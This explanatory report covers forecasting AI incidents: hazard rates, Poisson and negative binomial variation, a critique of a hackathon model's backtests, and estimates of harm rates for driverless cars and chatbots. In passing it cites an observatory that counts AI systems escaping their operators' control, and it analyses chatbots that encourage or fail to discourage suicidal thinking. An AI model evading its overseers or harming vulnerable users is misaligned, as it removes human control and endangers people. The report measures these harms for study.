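# Recasting questions about single AI events as rates, distributions and scenario forecasts

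## What does it mean to recast a question about one event?

Many questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are about whether, or when, a single event will happen, such as the first major AI disaster. These event questions are hard to forecast because the event may have no precedent, and the forecast can be checked against only one outcome. Forecasters therefore often recast the question by working on a related one instead. The related question is usually about an aggregate (a count, total, average or share over many cases), a yearly rate, or what would happen under stated assumptions.

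The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). A typical event question in the survey is whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

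Any such question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide its answer, and small changes to them can change the forecast substantially. In October 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus showed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. The forecast was 40% for a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

The question also needs a rule for what counts as "AI-driven". A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in a US airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connected the strike with the American military's growing use of AI to choose targets. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg reported that the Maven targeting system had recommended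 the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and AI's role remains unresolved. The death toll is three times the threshold in the running example, so whether such an event has already happened depends on how large a part AI must play. The prediction-market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses a strict rule that counts only harm that follows directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and does not add up damage from separate incidents.

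### Four ways to recast the question

The most direct recasting is to ask how many AI incidents a database will record in a year. An AI incident is a real-world event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), includes alleged harms and requires only that the AI played an important part. The environmental group Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives the database's total for 2025 as 362, up from fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Questions about such counts can be resolved almost mechanically. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked about healthcare incidents and hazards in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The site would resolve the question by adding up the monthly figures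 on the monitor's chart, which totalled 59 for February to May 2024 and 103 for the same months of 2025.

A count of harms can rise just because people use AI more. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held, and the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template question that specifies the exposure, which is how many harmful events occur per period among a given group of people or systems in a given risky situation. In its example, the exposure is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harmful events are the conversations each year in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Counts and rates can show different trends. In *AI Incident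 Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the number of driverless-car incidents was flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell, though by little enough that chance could explain it.

Another recasting keeps the single event but spreads it over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. (An "AI hazard" is something else: in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it means a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.) Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the event happens within the period is

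P = 1 − e^(−H).

With a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, H is 0.5 after ten years and the probability that the event has happened is 39%. The probability is lower than 50% because some of the later risk falls in futures where the event has already happened. It passes 50% after about 14 years. Repeating the calculation for every year gives a full distribution of dates, and a forecaster who starts with such a distribution can work back to the hazard rates. In the running example, the recast question is how likely the first AI-driven event of the required size is in 2027, in 2028 if 2027 passes without one, and so on to 2050.

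A forecaster can also use a reference class, which is the set of past cases with which a new case is compared, and a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that class. For the running example, the class might be earlier technologies, and the base rate would be the share of them that caused a disaster of this size within some number of years of wide use. The choice of class affects the result. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of a very deadly war, one forecaster counted the two world wars and took a base rate of two per hundred years, or about 18% over a decade. Another calculation, from data on the years 1400 to 2000, gave 21.5% over a decade. The figures are close, but nobody has a comparably natural class for AI disasters.

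The remaining recasting is the scenario-conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if a stated scenario comes about. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey described a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical work. The median expert expected the cybercrime losses that reach the FBI's statistics to total $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The same device works for the running example, with one probability of the 50-death event for each scenario. To get back to a single probability, the forecaster multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of the event within it and adds up the products:

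P(event) = P(slow) × P(event if slow) + P(rapid) × P(event if rapid) + …

The sum must run over scenarios that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility.

### Why aggregates are easier to forecast

The usual first model for counts is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a given average rate. The standard deviation of a count, its typical distance from the mean, is then the square root of the mean. A yearly count with a mean of 400 has a standard deviation of 20, so in about 95 years out of 100 it lands between 360 and 440, within 10% of the mean. Larger counts vary less relative to their mean. At a mean of 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, or 1%.

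A forecaster who knows the mean can thus predict the count closely, and one whose estimate of the mean is badly wrong will find out within a year. If one forecaster expects 400 incidents and another expects 800, a result near 400 lies 14 standard deviations below the second forecast and refutes it.

Suppose the same two people disagree by the same factor about a single event, with one putting its yearly probability at 5% and the other at 10%. A year without the event favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.06 (95% divided by 90%), so it would take about 55 such years to favour it by a factor of 20. A year with the event favours the higher estimate by a factor of about two, so one year's outcome does little to settle the disagreement either way.

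This depends on the cases being largely independent, so that one case going badly does not make the others more likely to go badly. Chance circumstances then make some cases turn out better and others worse, and these effects mostly cancel. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, suggest that this is why terrorism shows regular patterns worldwide even though each attack has its own local causes. They compare it with birth rates, which are regular even though each conception depends heavily on circumstance.

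It takes surprisingly little dependence to spoil the cancelling. Imagine 8,000 AI deployments, each with a 5% chance of an incident in a given year. The expected number of incidents is 400. If n deployments each have probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the count (the square of its standard deviation) is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

If deployments are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 19. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 175, so a year with 200 or 600 incidents would be unremarkable. Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than a Poisson process would produce. It is a natural worry for AI because many products run on the same few models, and one faulty update can reach all of them at once.

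### The example of earthquakes

Earthquake scientists have for decades distinguished between single events and aggregates. According to the US Geological Survey's (USGS) *Can you predict earthquakes?*, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, which would require specifying its date and time, place and magnitude. USGS scientists can calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a given number of years. They do so partly from the past frequency of large earthquakes. In a USGS example, a region with four earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in 200 years has an average rate of 2% a year. USGS's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015) estimates that earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7 occur about once every 6.3 years across the state, and that the chance of at least one of magnitude 8 or larger within 30 years is about 7%.

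The worldwide earthquake counts in USGS's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* show how steady such aggregates are. From 2000 to 2021, earthquakes with magnitudes from 7 to 7.9 averaged 13.8 a year, with a standard deviation of 3.9, almost exactly what a Poisson process would produce. For magnitudes from 6 to 6.9, the mean was 137 and the standard deviation was 21, compared with 12 for a Poisson process. These earthquakes are not fully independent, because one large shock can set off others. Even so, a forecaster who predicted "about 137" every year would usually have been within about 15%.

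The same records give an exceedance probability, the chance that a single event is at least a given size. Of the 3,351 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in those years, 27 reached magnitude 8, or about one in 124.

The attempt to predict one earthquake near Parkfield, California, shows how hard it is to date a single event. Six moderate earthquakes occurred there between 1857 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Studies gave the next one a 95% chance of arriving before 1993, as Roeloffs and Langbein (1994) recount in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*. In October 1992 a smaller shock led to a public warning of a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, which proved a false alarm. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, with no obvious precursors despite the dense network of instruments around it, as Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) report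 in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judge the prediction a failure and add that a simple null hypothesis would have led one to expect the 2004 earthquake anyway. A Poisson process averaging one earthquake every 22 years gives only about a 30% chance of one in the eight years from 1985 to the end of 1992. The past rate was sound enough, but it didn't justify predicting a date with near certainty.

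Even for earthquakes, some aggregates are hard to forecast. Oklahoma had 41 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in 2010 and 888 in 2015, so a forecast for 2015 based on the 2010 rate would have been too low by a factor of more than 20. Deaths vary even more. USGS lists 231 earthquake deaths worldwide for 2000 and 298,101 for 2004. Two years, 2004 and 2010, account for about 65% of all deaths from 2000 to 2019. Totals like these come from a heavy-tailed distribution, where very large values are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. Adding up many cases does little to stabilize such a total, because one or two cases can outweigh all the rest. A forecast of yearly deaths from AI may have this problem even if a forecast of the yearly number of incidents does not.

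### Two purposes of recasting

A forecaster may recast a question about one event as a question about many similar events, then use the result to answer the original question. Clauset and Woodard used data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely a single attack was to be as deadly as those of 11 September 2001. From this they calculated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack of that size over the whole period, even though nearly all the attacks in the data were much smaller.

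For the running example, the return step might multiply the yearly number of AI incidents by the exceedance probability for 50 deaths or $100 billion. If, purely for illustration, there are 400 incidents a year and one in 20,000 is large enough, the hazard rate is 2% a year. The cumulative hazard over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 is then 0.48, and the probability of at least one such event is 38%. If one incident in 5,000 is large enough, the probability is 85%. Both cases assume the same number of incidents, so even a perfect forecast of that number would not help to choose between them.

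The other purpose is to replace the question with a different one, because the new one is more useful or the old one can't realistically be answered. USGS does this openly by focusing on long-term measures such as safer structures rather than on short-term prediction. An engineer deciding how strong to make a bridge needs to know how much shaking to expect over the bridge's lifetime, but doesn't need to know when it will happen. Similarly, *AI incident forecasting*, a prize-winning hackathon project, fitted statistical models to the AI Incident Database and projected a 6- to 11-fold rise in incidents within five years. It presented the result as evidence about which kinds of risk deserve attention first, a purpose that doesn't require estimating the chance of a disaster.

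Recasting a question causes problems when someone treats the answer to the new question as an answer to the original. A sixfold rise in incidents would matter greatly to a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire. But it would raise the chance of a 50-death event sixfold only if the mix of small and large incidents stayed the same. If the rise were mostly misinformation, that chance might hardly change.

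## Can the yearly number of AI incidents be forecast?

The yearly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database has grown by roughly half each year since 2022. This growth has been steady enough for a simple statistical model to predict the next year's total to within about 20%. Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain, because small errors in the growth rate compound and growth must slow at some point.

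### The record so far

The database listed 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Human editors check each submission, which improves the records but slows the work. The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages, found 435 in January 2026 alone. Anyone writing a forecasting question about "the number of AI incidents" therefore has to specify a database.

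A forecast also has to state the date on which the incidents will be counted. Editors keep adding incidents from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), so a year's total keeps changing after the year ends. For 2022, Surfshark found 91 incidents in data from June 2023, while later data show 98. For 2025, TechRound reported a total of 346, which it took from the news site Cybernews, while the AI Index gives 362.

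The 2025 total has grown since then. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database in those three months. Of the first 122, 72 happened in 2026, 37 in 2025 and 10 in earlier years, and three have no date. The 37 would bring the 2025 total to about 400, so a forecast of 380 would have looked too high in April 2026 and too low by August.

By 19 September, the AI Incident Database held an estimated 210 incidents from 2026. The total has to be estimated because each incident gets a number when it enters the database, whatever year it happened in. The numbers rose from 1361 at the end of January to 1697 on 19 September, according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. If 59% of those 336 additions happened in 2026, as in the May to July sample, they account for about 200 incidents. Atherton's *AI Incident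 Roundup* for November to January (2026) lists another 13 from January. The estimate may be somewhat high, because Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) describes long searches for older incidents that the database had missed, especially in the Balkans.

### How the forecasting model works

The hackathon project that projected a 6- to 11-fold rise in incidents published its work in November 2025 and January 2026. Its model starts with a Poisson regression, a method of fitting a trend to counts. It treats the count in each year t as the result of a Poisson process with its own mean, μ_t. Leaving out some refinements that let the trend bend slightly, the equation is

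log μ_t = a + b t + c max(0, t − 2021).

Because the equation describes the logarithm of the mean, the expected count grows by a factor each year instead of by a fixed number. The factor is e^b up to 2021 and e^(b + c) afterwards. The term with c is the break in trend, which lets growth speed up after 2021 without changing the slower growth of the earlier years.

The fitting procedure looks for the values of a, b and c that make the recorded counts most probable. If y_t is the recorded count, this means maximizing

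Σ w_t (y_t log μ_t − μ_t),

where w_t is the weight of each year. The project gave recent years more weight. If the weight halved every three years, for example, 2015 would count for an eighth as much as 2024. Heavier weights on recent years help the model follow a change in growth, but they also make the forecast depend on fewer data.

Next, the project estimates the total for the unfinished year. It divides the count so far by the share of a year's incidents that had usually accumulated by the same month in past years. If there were 240 incidents by the end of October and the usual share was 80%, the estimate for the full year would be 300.

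This correction will tend to give too low an estimate, because the records for past years already include many late additions, while the current year's record is still missing some incidents from September and October. A better correction would compare the current year with what the database showed for each earlier year at the same point in that year. The project suggests doing this with weekly copies of the database, which go back to March 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* offers a chart of reporting lag, but that chart measures only the time from an incident to its first published report, not the further wait before the incident enters the database.

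A separate model, a multinomial logistic regression, splits the total among seven types of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use. Each type's share can change over time, but the shares always sum to 100%. Types whose share has recently surged get extra weight. The project then pulls the shares towards their historical averages and an equal split, more strongly for years further ahead.

To produce intervals, the project simulates future incidents many times. Each run draws a slightly different trend, based on the model's past errors, and adds random variation in the counts and in the shares. The middle 90% of the simulated totals for a year form that year's 90% interval. The project also adjusts the results to prevent dips that it considers implausible, so the model has little room to forecast a fall in incidents.

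### What three test years can show

The project backtested its model, which means checking it on years whose outcome is already known. For each year from 2022 to 2024, it fitted the model to the earlier years and forecast that year. It compared the results with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by the average recent growth rate.

| Year | Model's forecast | Recorded | Model's error | Baseline's error |
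|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Mean | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's mean error is clearly lower than the baseline's, but only because of 2024. In the other two years the baseline was closer, with a mean error of 12 compared with the model's 18. The project argues that doing well in a year of rapid growth matters most. That is reasonable, but one such year is little evidence that the model will do well in the next one.

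It is also easy to find a rule that fits three years of counts once they are known. "Add 50% to last year's count" would have given 147 for 2023 and about 224 for 2024, missing by only 2 and 9. That is no reason to trust the rule more than the project's model, because the 50% comes from looking at the actual counts. The break in trend raises a similar problem, since a forecaster at the end of 2022 would have had only one year of data after 2021 and little reason to put a break there.

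The backtests were also easier than real forecasting because they used counts that already included late additions, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The project switched off its correction for the unfinished year, so the backtests did not test that step.

The intervals have even less support. All three recorded totals fell inside the model's 90% intervals, but the project had adjusted the intervals' width using the same three years. At a narrower setting, the 2023 total fell outside its interval. Even without such tuning, three hits would be weak evidence that the intervals are reliable. Intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time have a 73% chance of containing three outcomes in a row, and intervals that contain it only 60% of the time still have a 22% chance.

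### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The project's median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, which is 17% below the AI Index's total of 362 and about 25% below a total of 400. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the data, since the project had 215 incidents for 2024 and the AI Index had 233. Scaling the AI Index's 2025 figure down in the same proportion gives 334, which would make the forecast about 10% too low.

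Most of 2025 was over when the project published its forecast, so an error of that size is less impressive than it would be for a forecast made a year ahead. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that the count for the first ten months had already passed the total for 2024. The forecast would fall short like this if its correction for the unfinished year missed late additions. All three backtest forecasts were also too low.

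The forecast was less accurate on the split by type of risk. The project's data had 83 incidents of malicious use in 2024, or 39% of the total, and its median forecast for 2025 was 76, or 25%. But in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the same database, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. In the Cybernews count, 179 of the 346 incidents in 2025 involved deepfakes.

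For socioeconomic and environmental harms, the forecast rose from 4 incidents in 2024 to 20 in 2025. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, whose classification differs slightly, shows no more than three in any year. The adjustment towards an equal split between types probably explains much of the difference. With seven types, an equal share is 14%, so the adjustment raises the share of a type that starts at 2% and lowers that of one that starts at 39%. For a regulator using the forecast to decide which risks to prepare for, the split would have been more misleading than the total.

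The median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents. If the database held about 210 incidents from 2026 by mid-September, that count must roughly double to reach the forecast. Incidents from the last months of the year and late additions could still bring it close, but a total below 438 looks more likely at present.

### How far can a count stray from its mean?

Even a forecaster who knows the true growth rate will miss the exact count, and a Poisson process understates by how much. A common way to allow for overdispersion is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

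variance = μ + α μ².

The first term is the Poisson variance. The second reflects variation in the underlying rate, which may be higher in one year because of an election, a popular new tool or a faulty product. The number α measures how strong that variation is, and when α is zero, only the Poisson variance remains.

With a mean of 400 and α = 0.1, the variance is 400 + 0.1 × 400² = 16,400, and the standard deviation is 128, compared with 20 for a Poisson process. The count would fall between roughly 190 and 690 in about 95 years out of 100.

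Overdispersion also limits how much the relative spread shrinks as counts grow. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation falls only from 32.0% of the mean at 400 incidents to 31.6% at 10,000, because this ratio can't fall below the square root of α.

The way editors work adds to the variation. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo. Most of these were added because one editor decided to look, so they are not independent. According to the hackathon project, a single person had compiled half of the reports in the database, so a change in that person's habits could noticeably change the yearly total.

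Other databases show large swings too. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports on an observatory, run by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that tracks AI systems escaping their operators' control. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. If both months had the same Poisson mean, the standard deviation of the difference between them would be about 22, but the difference was 148. The underlying rate may have jumped, or incidents may arrive in clusters around a constant long-run average. Two months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two lead to very different forecasts for August.

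The same difficulty affects any estimate of α for the AI Incident Database. One simple method is to take the squared error of each forecast, subtract the forecast to remove the Poisson variance, and divide by the square of the forecast. Averaging the results over the three backtest years gives an α of about 0.014, which implies a standard deviation of about 52 at a mean of 400. This estimate depends almost entirely on the forecast error for 2023, and a few more years of data could easily double or halve it.

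For the 2026 forecast of 438, it gives a 95% range of roughly 330 to 550. That range includes both a total slightly below the AI Index's figure for 2025 and another rise of about 50%. A single year's count is therefore enough to reject a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two, but often not one that is wrong by a fifth.

### Will incidents rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030?

The project's median forecasts grow by about 45% a year and reach 1,902 incidents in 2030, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The project calculated its headline 6- to 11-fold rise by dividing the ends of this interval by 215, which it labelled as the 2025 figure. But its own table gives 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the forecast for 2025. The rise is about 4- to 8-fold from 302, or about 3.5- to 7-fold from the 362 incidents that the AI Index later reported.

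The project also described the ends of the interval as a best case and a worst case, but even if the model is right, a 90% interval leaves a 10% chance that the count falls outside it. The interval is also rather narrow for a forecast so far ahead. Starting from 302 incidents, growth of 35% a year instead of the model's 45% gives about 1,350 in 2030, which is near the bottom of the interval. Growth of 55% gives about 2,700, which is above the top.

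The project's interval for 2030 may also be far too narrow compared with its short-range intervals. Its backtest intervals have a reported average relative width of 1.682. If this means the width divided by the forecast, the one-year-ahead forecast of 204 for 2024 would typically have had an interval about 340 incidents wide. The 2030 interval is only 0.66 times as wide as its median, though uncertainty should grow the further ahead a forecast goes.

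More fundamentally, growth of 45% a year can't continue indefinitely. At that rate, the count would reach about 12,000 in 2035 and 3 million in 2050, or more than 8,000 new incidents a day. Human editors could not review that many, and newspapers would stop reporting common types of incident long before then. The project expects the rate to level off once people have fully adopted AI. Better safeguards could slow the growth earlier, and the project made no allowance for new laws or other policies.

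A logistic curve is the standard way to describe growth towards a ceiling. If K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate, the growth rate at a count of μ is

r (1 − μ/K).

While μ is small compared with the ceiling K, growth is almost exponential. When μ reaches half of K, the growth rate has fallen to half of r.

The ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose the count is 362 in 2025 and is growing at a rate equivalent to 45% a year. Exponential growth would give a count of about 520 in 2026, and logistic growth with a ceiling of 1,000 would give about 500. This difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year, so a forecaster could not use the 2026 count to determine which curve is right. By 2030, however, the exponential curve reaches about 2,320 and the logistic curve only about 910.

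This is why accurate forecasts one year ahead don't show that the model will work five years ahead. A forecaster could instead give separate projections for several ceilings and growth rates, and assign a probability to each. The combined interval for 2030 would be wider than the project's and would extend to much lower numbers.

### What a yearly total leaves out

A yearly total doesn't show how severe the incidents were. Atherton's list for May to July includes the deadly strike on the school in Minab and a name-reading system that reportedly skipped and misannounced graduates at a college in Arizona, and each adds one to the total. The MIT AI Risk Repository rates the database's incidents for severity in 13 categories of harm, so a forecaster could project serious incidents separately. That forecast would be less certain because there are fewer serious incidents.

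The total does not show how many people suffered harm either. The database counts a deepfake advertising scam that took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedish investors as one incident, the same as a call in which a cloned voice cost a man in Indore, India, about $2,000. Repeated failures can also share an entry, as when Waymo's driverless cars reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. If editors had given each pass its own entry, the total would have been higher with no change in the harm.

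The causes of AI incidents can change while the yearly total follows a smooth trend. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents that people caused deliberately rose each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. A company can reduce incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness by building better systems, but more capable systems may make deliberate misuse easier.

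Cyberattacks involving AI have changed especially fast. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a collection of published reports, lists 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Those in which AI carried out part of the attack with some autonomy, instead of only assisting a human, rose from 13 to 79. A forecaster who looked only at the total, which roughly doubled, would have missed the sixfold rise in the attacks that depended most on AI.

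A yearly total also loses the order of events. By 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after the Minab strike of 28 February, the chatbots Gemini and Grok had reportedly misidentified a photograph of the victims' graveyard as a picture of an unrelated disaster. The database has separate entries for the strike and the chatbots' errors, although the errors could not have happened without the strike. Near misses that come before a disaster give regulators and companies a chance to prevent it, but the yearly total would be the same if the near misses had come afterwards.

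## What does a rising incident count measure?

A count of AI incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because databases record more of the harm that occurs. The three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded.

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, from 233 to 362. If use of AI doubled and the share recorded stayed the same, the harm rate fell by about 22%, since 2 × 0.78 is about 1.55. Other combinations fit the same two totals:

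| Exposure | Harm rate | Share recorded | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Down 22% | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Unchanged | Up 55% | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% | Doubled |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% | Unchanged |

The count alone is not enough to choose between these rows. That takes separate evidence about exposure and recording, because someone who knows the count and two of the factors can work out the third. The quantity a person needs also depends on the decision they face. An official planning help for victims needs the total harm, while somebody deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the harm rate, and the two can move in opposite directions.

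### How harms get into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe recording as a funnel with six steps. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, and a record of it must survive. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Because the pass rates at each step multiply, small changes in each can produce a large change in the count. If the share of harms reaching each step that pass it rises from 50% to 60%, the share that reaches the database rises from 1.6% to 4.7%, and the count triples with no change in the harm.

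Some harms are far more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot that gives an American user a shocking answer may be in the news within days. If a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world penalises people with certain postcodes, its victims may never learn that AI was involved. A rising count therefore mostly reflects sudden, visible harms.

### A test on driverless cars

Researchers can check a count of driverless-car incidents based on news stories against a nearly complete one. California requires every company that tests such cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025 with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database.

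The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. News of a crash can come late, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and even that could be due to chance.

Small numbers account for part of the mismatch. The database never has more than four of these incidents in a month, while California has up to 22 collisions. Suppose that collisions average eight a month with a standard deviation of five, and that journalists report one in 13 of them, chosen at random. Even then, the correlation would be only about 0.45. The actual correlation is well below that, so the press probably isn't choosing at random. The database series also includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision, so the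 two series don't cover quite the same cars.

The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and recent trend of the counts. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that equals 0 at the level of chance and 1 for a perfect match. Here it was

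(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Much of this disagreement was unavoidable. In 54% of months the database had no incidents at all, which put those months in a phase that California's reports never produced. In the other months the phases matched about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although its dates span only 74, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

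Monthly changes in the database thus barely track monthly changes in collisions. Yearly totals could track collisions better, because random gaps in coverage matter less in larger counts. But a lasting shift in what journalists find newsworthy would distort yearly totals too.

### What can expert judgement add?

The researchers conclude that experts who know how companies deploy a technology can learn more from the database than a statistical model can. To show this, they tried to find the turning points in California's driverless-car risk without using the mileage data. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars less safe, so collisions rise mainly with miles driven. They searched the incident reports for signs that companies had started or stopped operating, and found Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident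 in October 2023. The period of highest risk in the official record falls roughly between the two Cruise dates.

This is weak evidence for expert panels. The researchers used the official figures elsewhere in the same paper, so they were not blind to them. More seriously, they assumed an answer to the question people would most want to ask the panel, whether the cars are becoming more dangerous per mile. They acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

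News coverage can also make expert judgments seem better supported than they are. In a blog post, the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale.

Exposure is harder to measure for deepfakes than for cars because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, the researchers used the "stars" that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given eight popular deepfake tools. They halved each star's weight every 24 months. They also adjusted for public attention, which they measured by Google searches for "deepfake". Across the 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, the adjusted rate jumped in March 2022 and never returned to its earlier level, while the raw count surged only in 2023.

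The jump remained when the researchers varied the half-life and other settings, but that doesn't show that stars are a good measure of exposure. People can star a tool they never use, and one user can make thousands of deepfakes. The adjustment for searches may also remove part of the real trend, since a wave of deepfake fraud would lead more people to search for the word.

Even the label for the period since 2022 was a matter of judgement. The six-phase rules classified the period as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any outside intervention had structurally reduced the risk. A government would respond very differently to those two labels.

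### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues start from their template question, which fixes the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods. Dividing one by the other gives the harm rate, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
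|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as official crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if there are none, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable.

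The researchers applied this to their example of harmful chatbot responses to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model's estimate of the number of harms described in those entries was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Almost all of the 2025 harms came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of harms at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase is a believable measure of how much worse chatbots had become.

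For a better estimate, the researchers used OpenAI's figures. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots. They estimated that about 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI introduced newer models.

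| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating", with medium confidence. Total harm grew, but the average conversation became safer. When the researchers simulated errors in their estimates, 59% of the runs came out as mitigating, 32% as unclassifiable and 10% as escalating.

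By these estimates, exposure tripled and the harm rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, so the number of harms grew about 1.7-fold. Entries grew sixfold, so the number of entries per harm grew about 3.6-fold. That figure is rough because there are so few entries, but better recording explains more of the rise in entries than the growth in harm does.

The simulation treats harm and exposure as separate estimates, but the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they have the number of users wrong, both figures are wrong in the same proportion and the harm rate stays the same. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's figures for undesired responses. It also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, although OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years.

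Yearly totals also hide a reversal within 2025. The researchers assume the US had about 34 million weekly chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. That works out at about 31,000 harmful conversations a week at the start and 29,000 at the end, despite seven times as many users. Extrapolating the 1.7-fold yearly rise into 2026 would extend a trend that had already reversed. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

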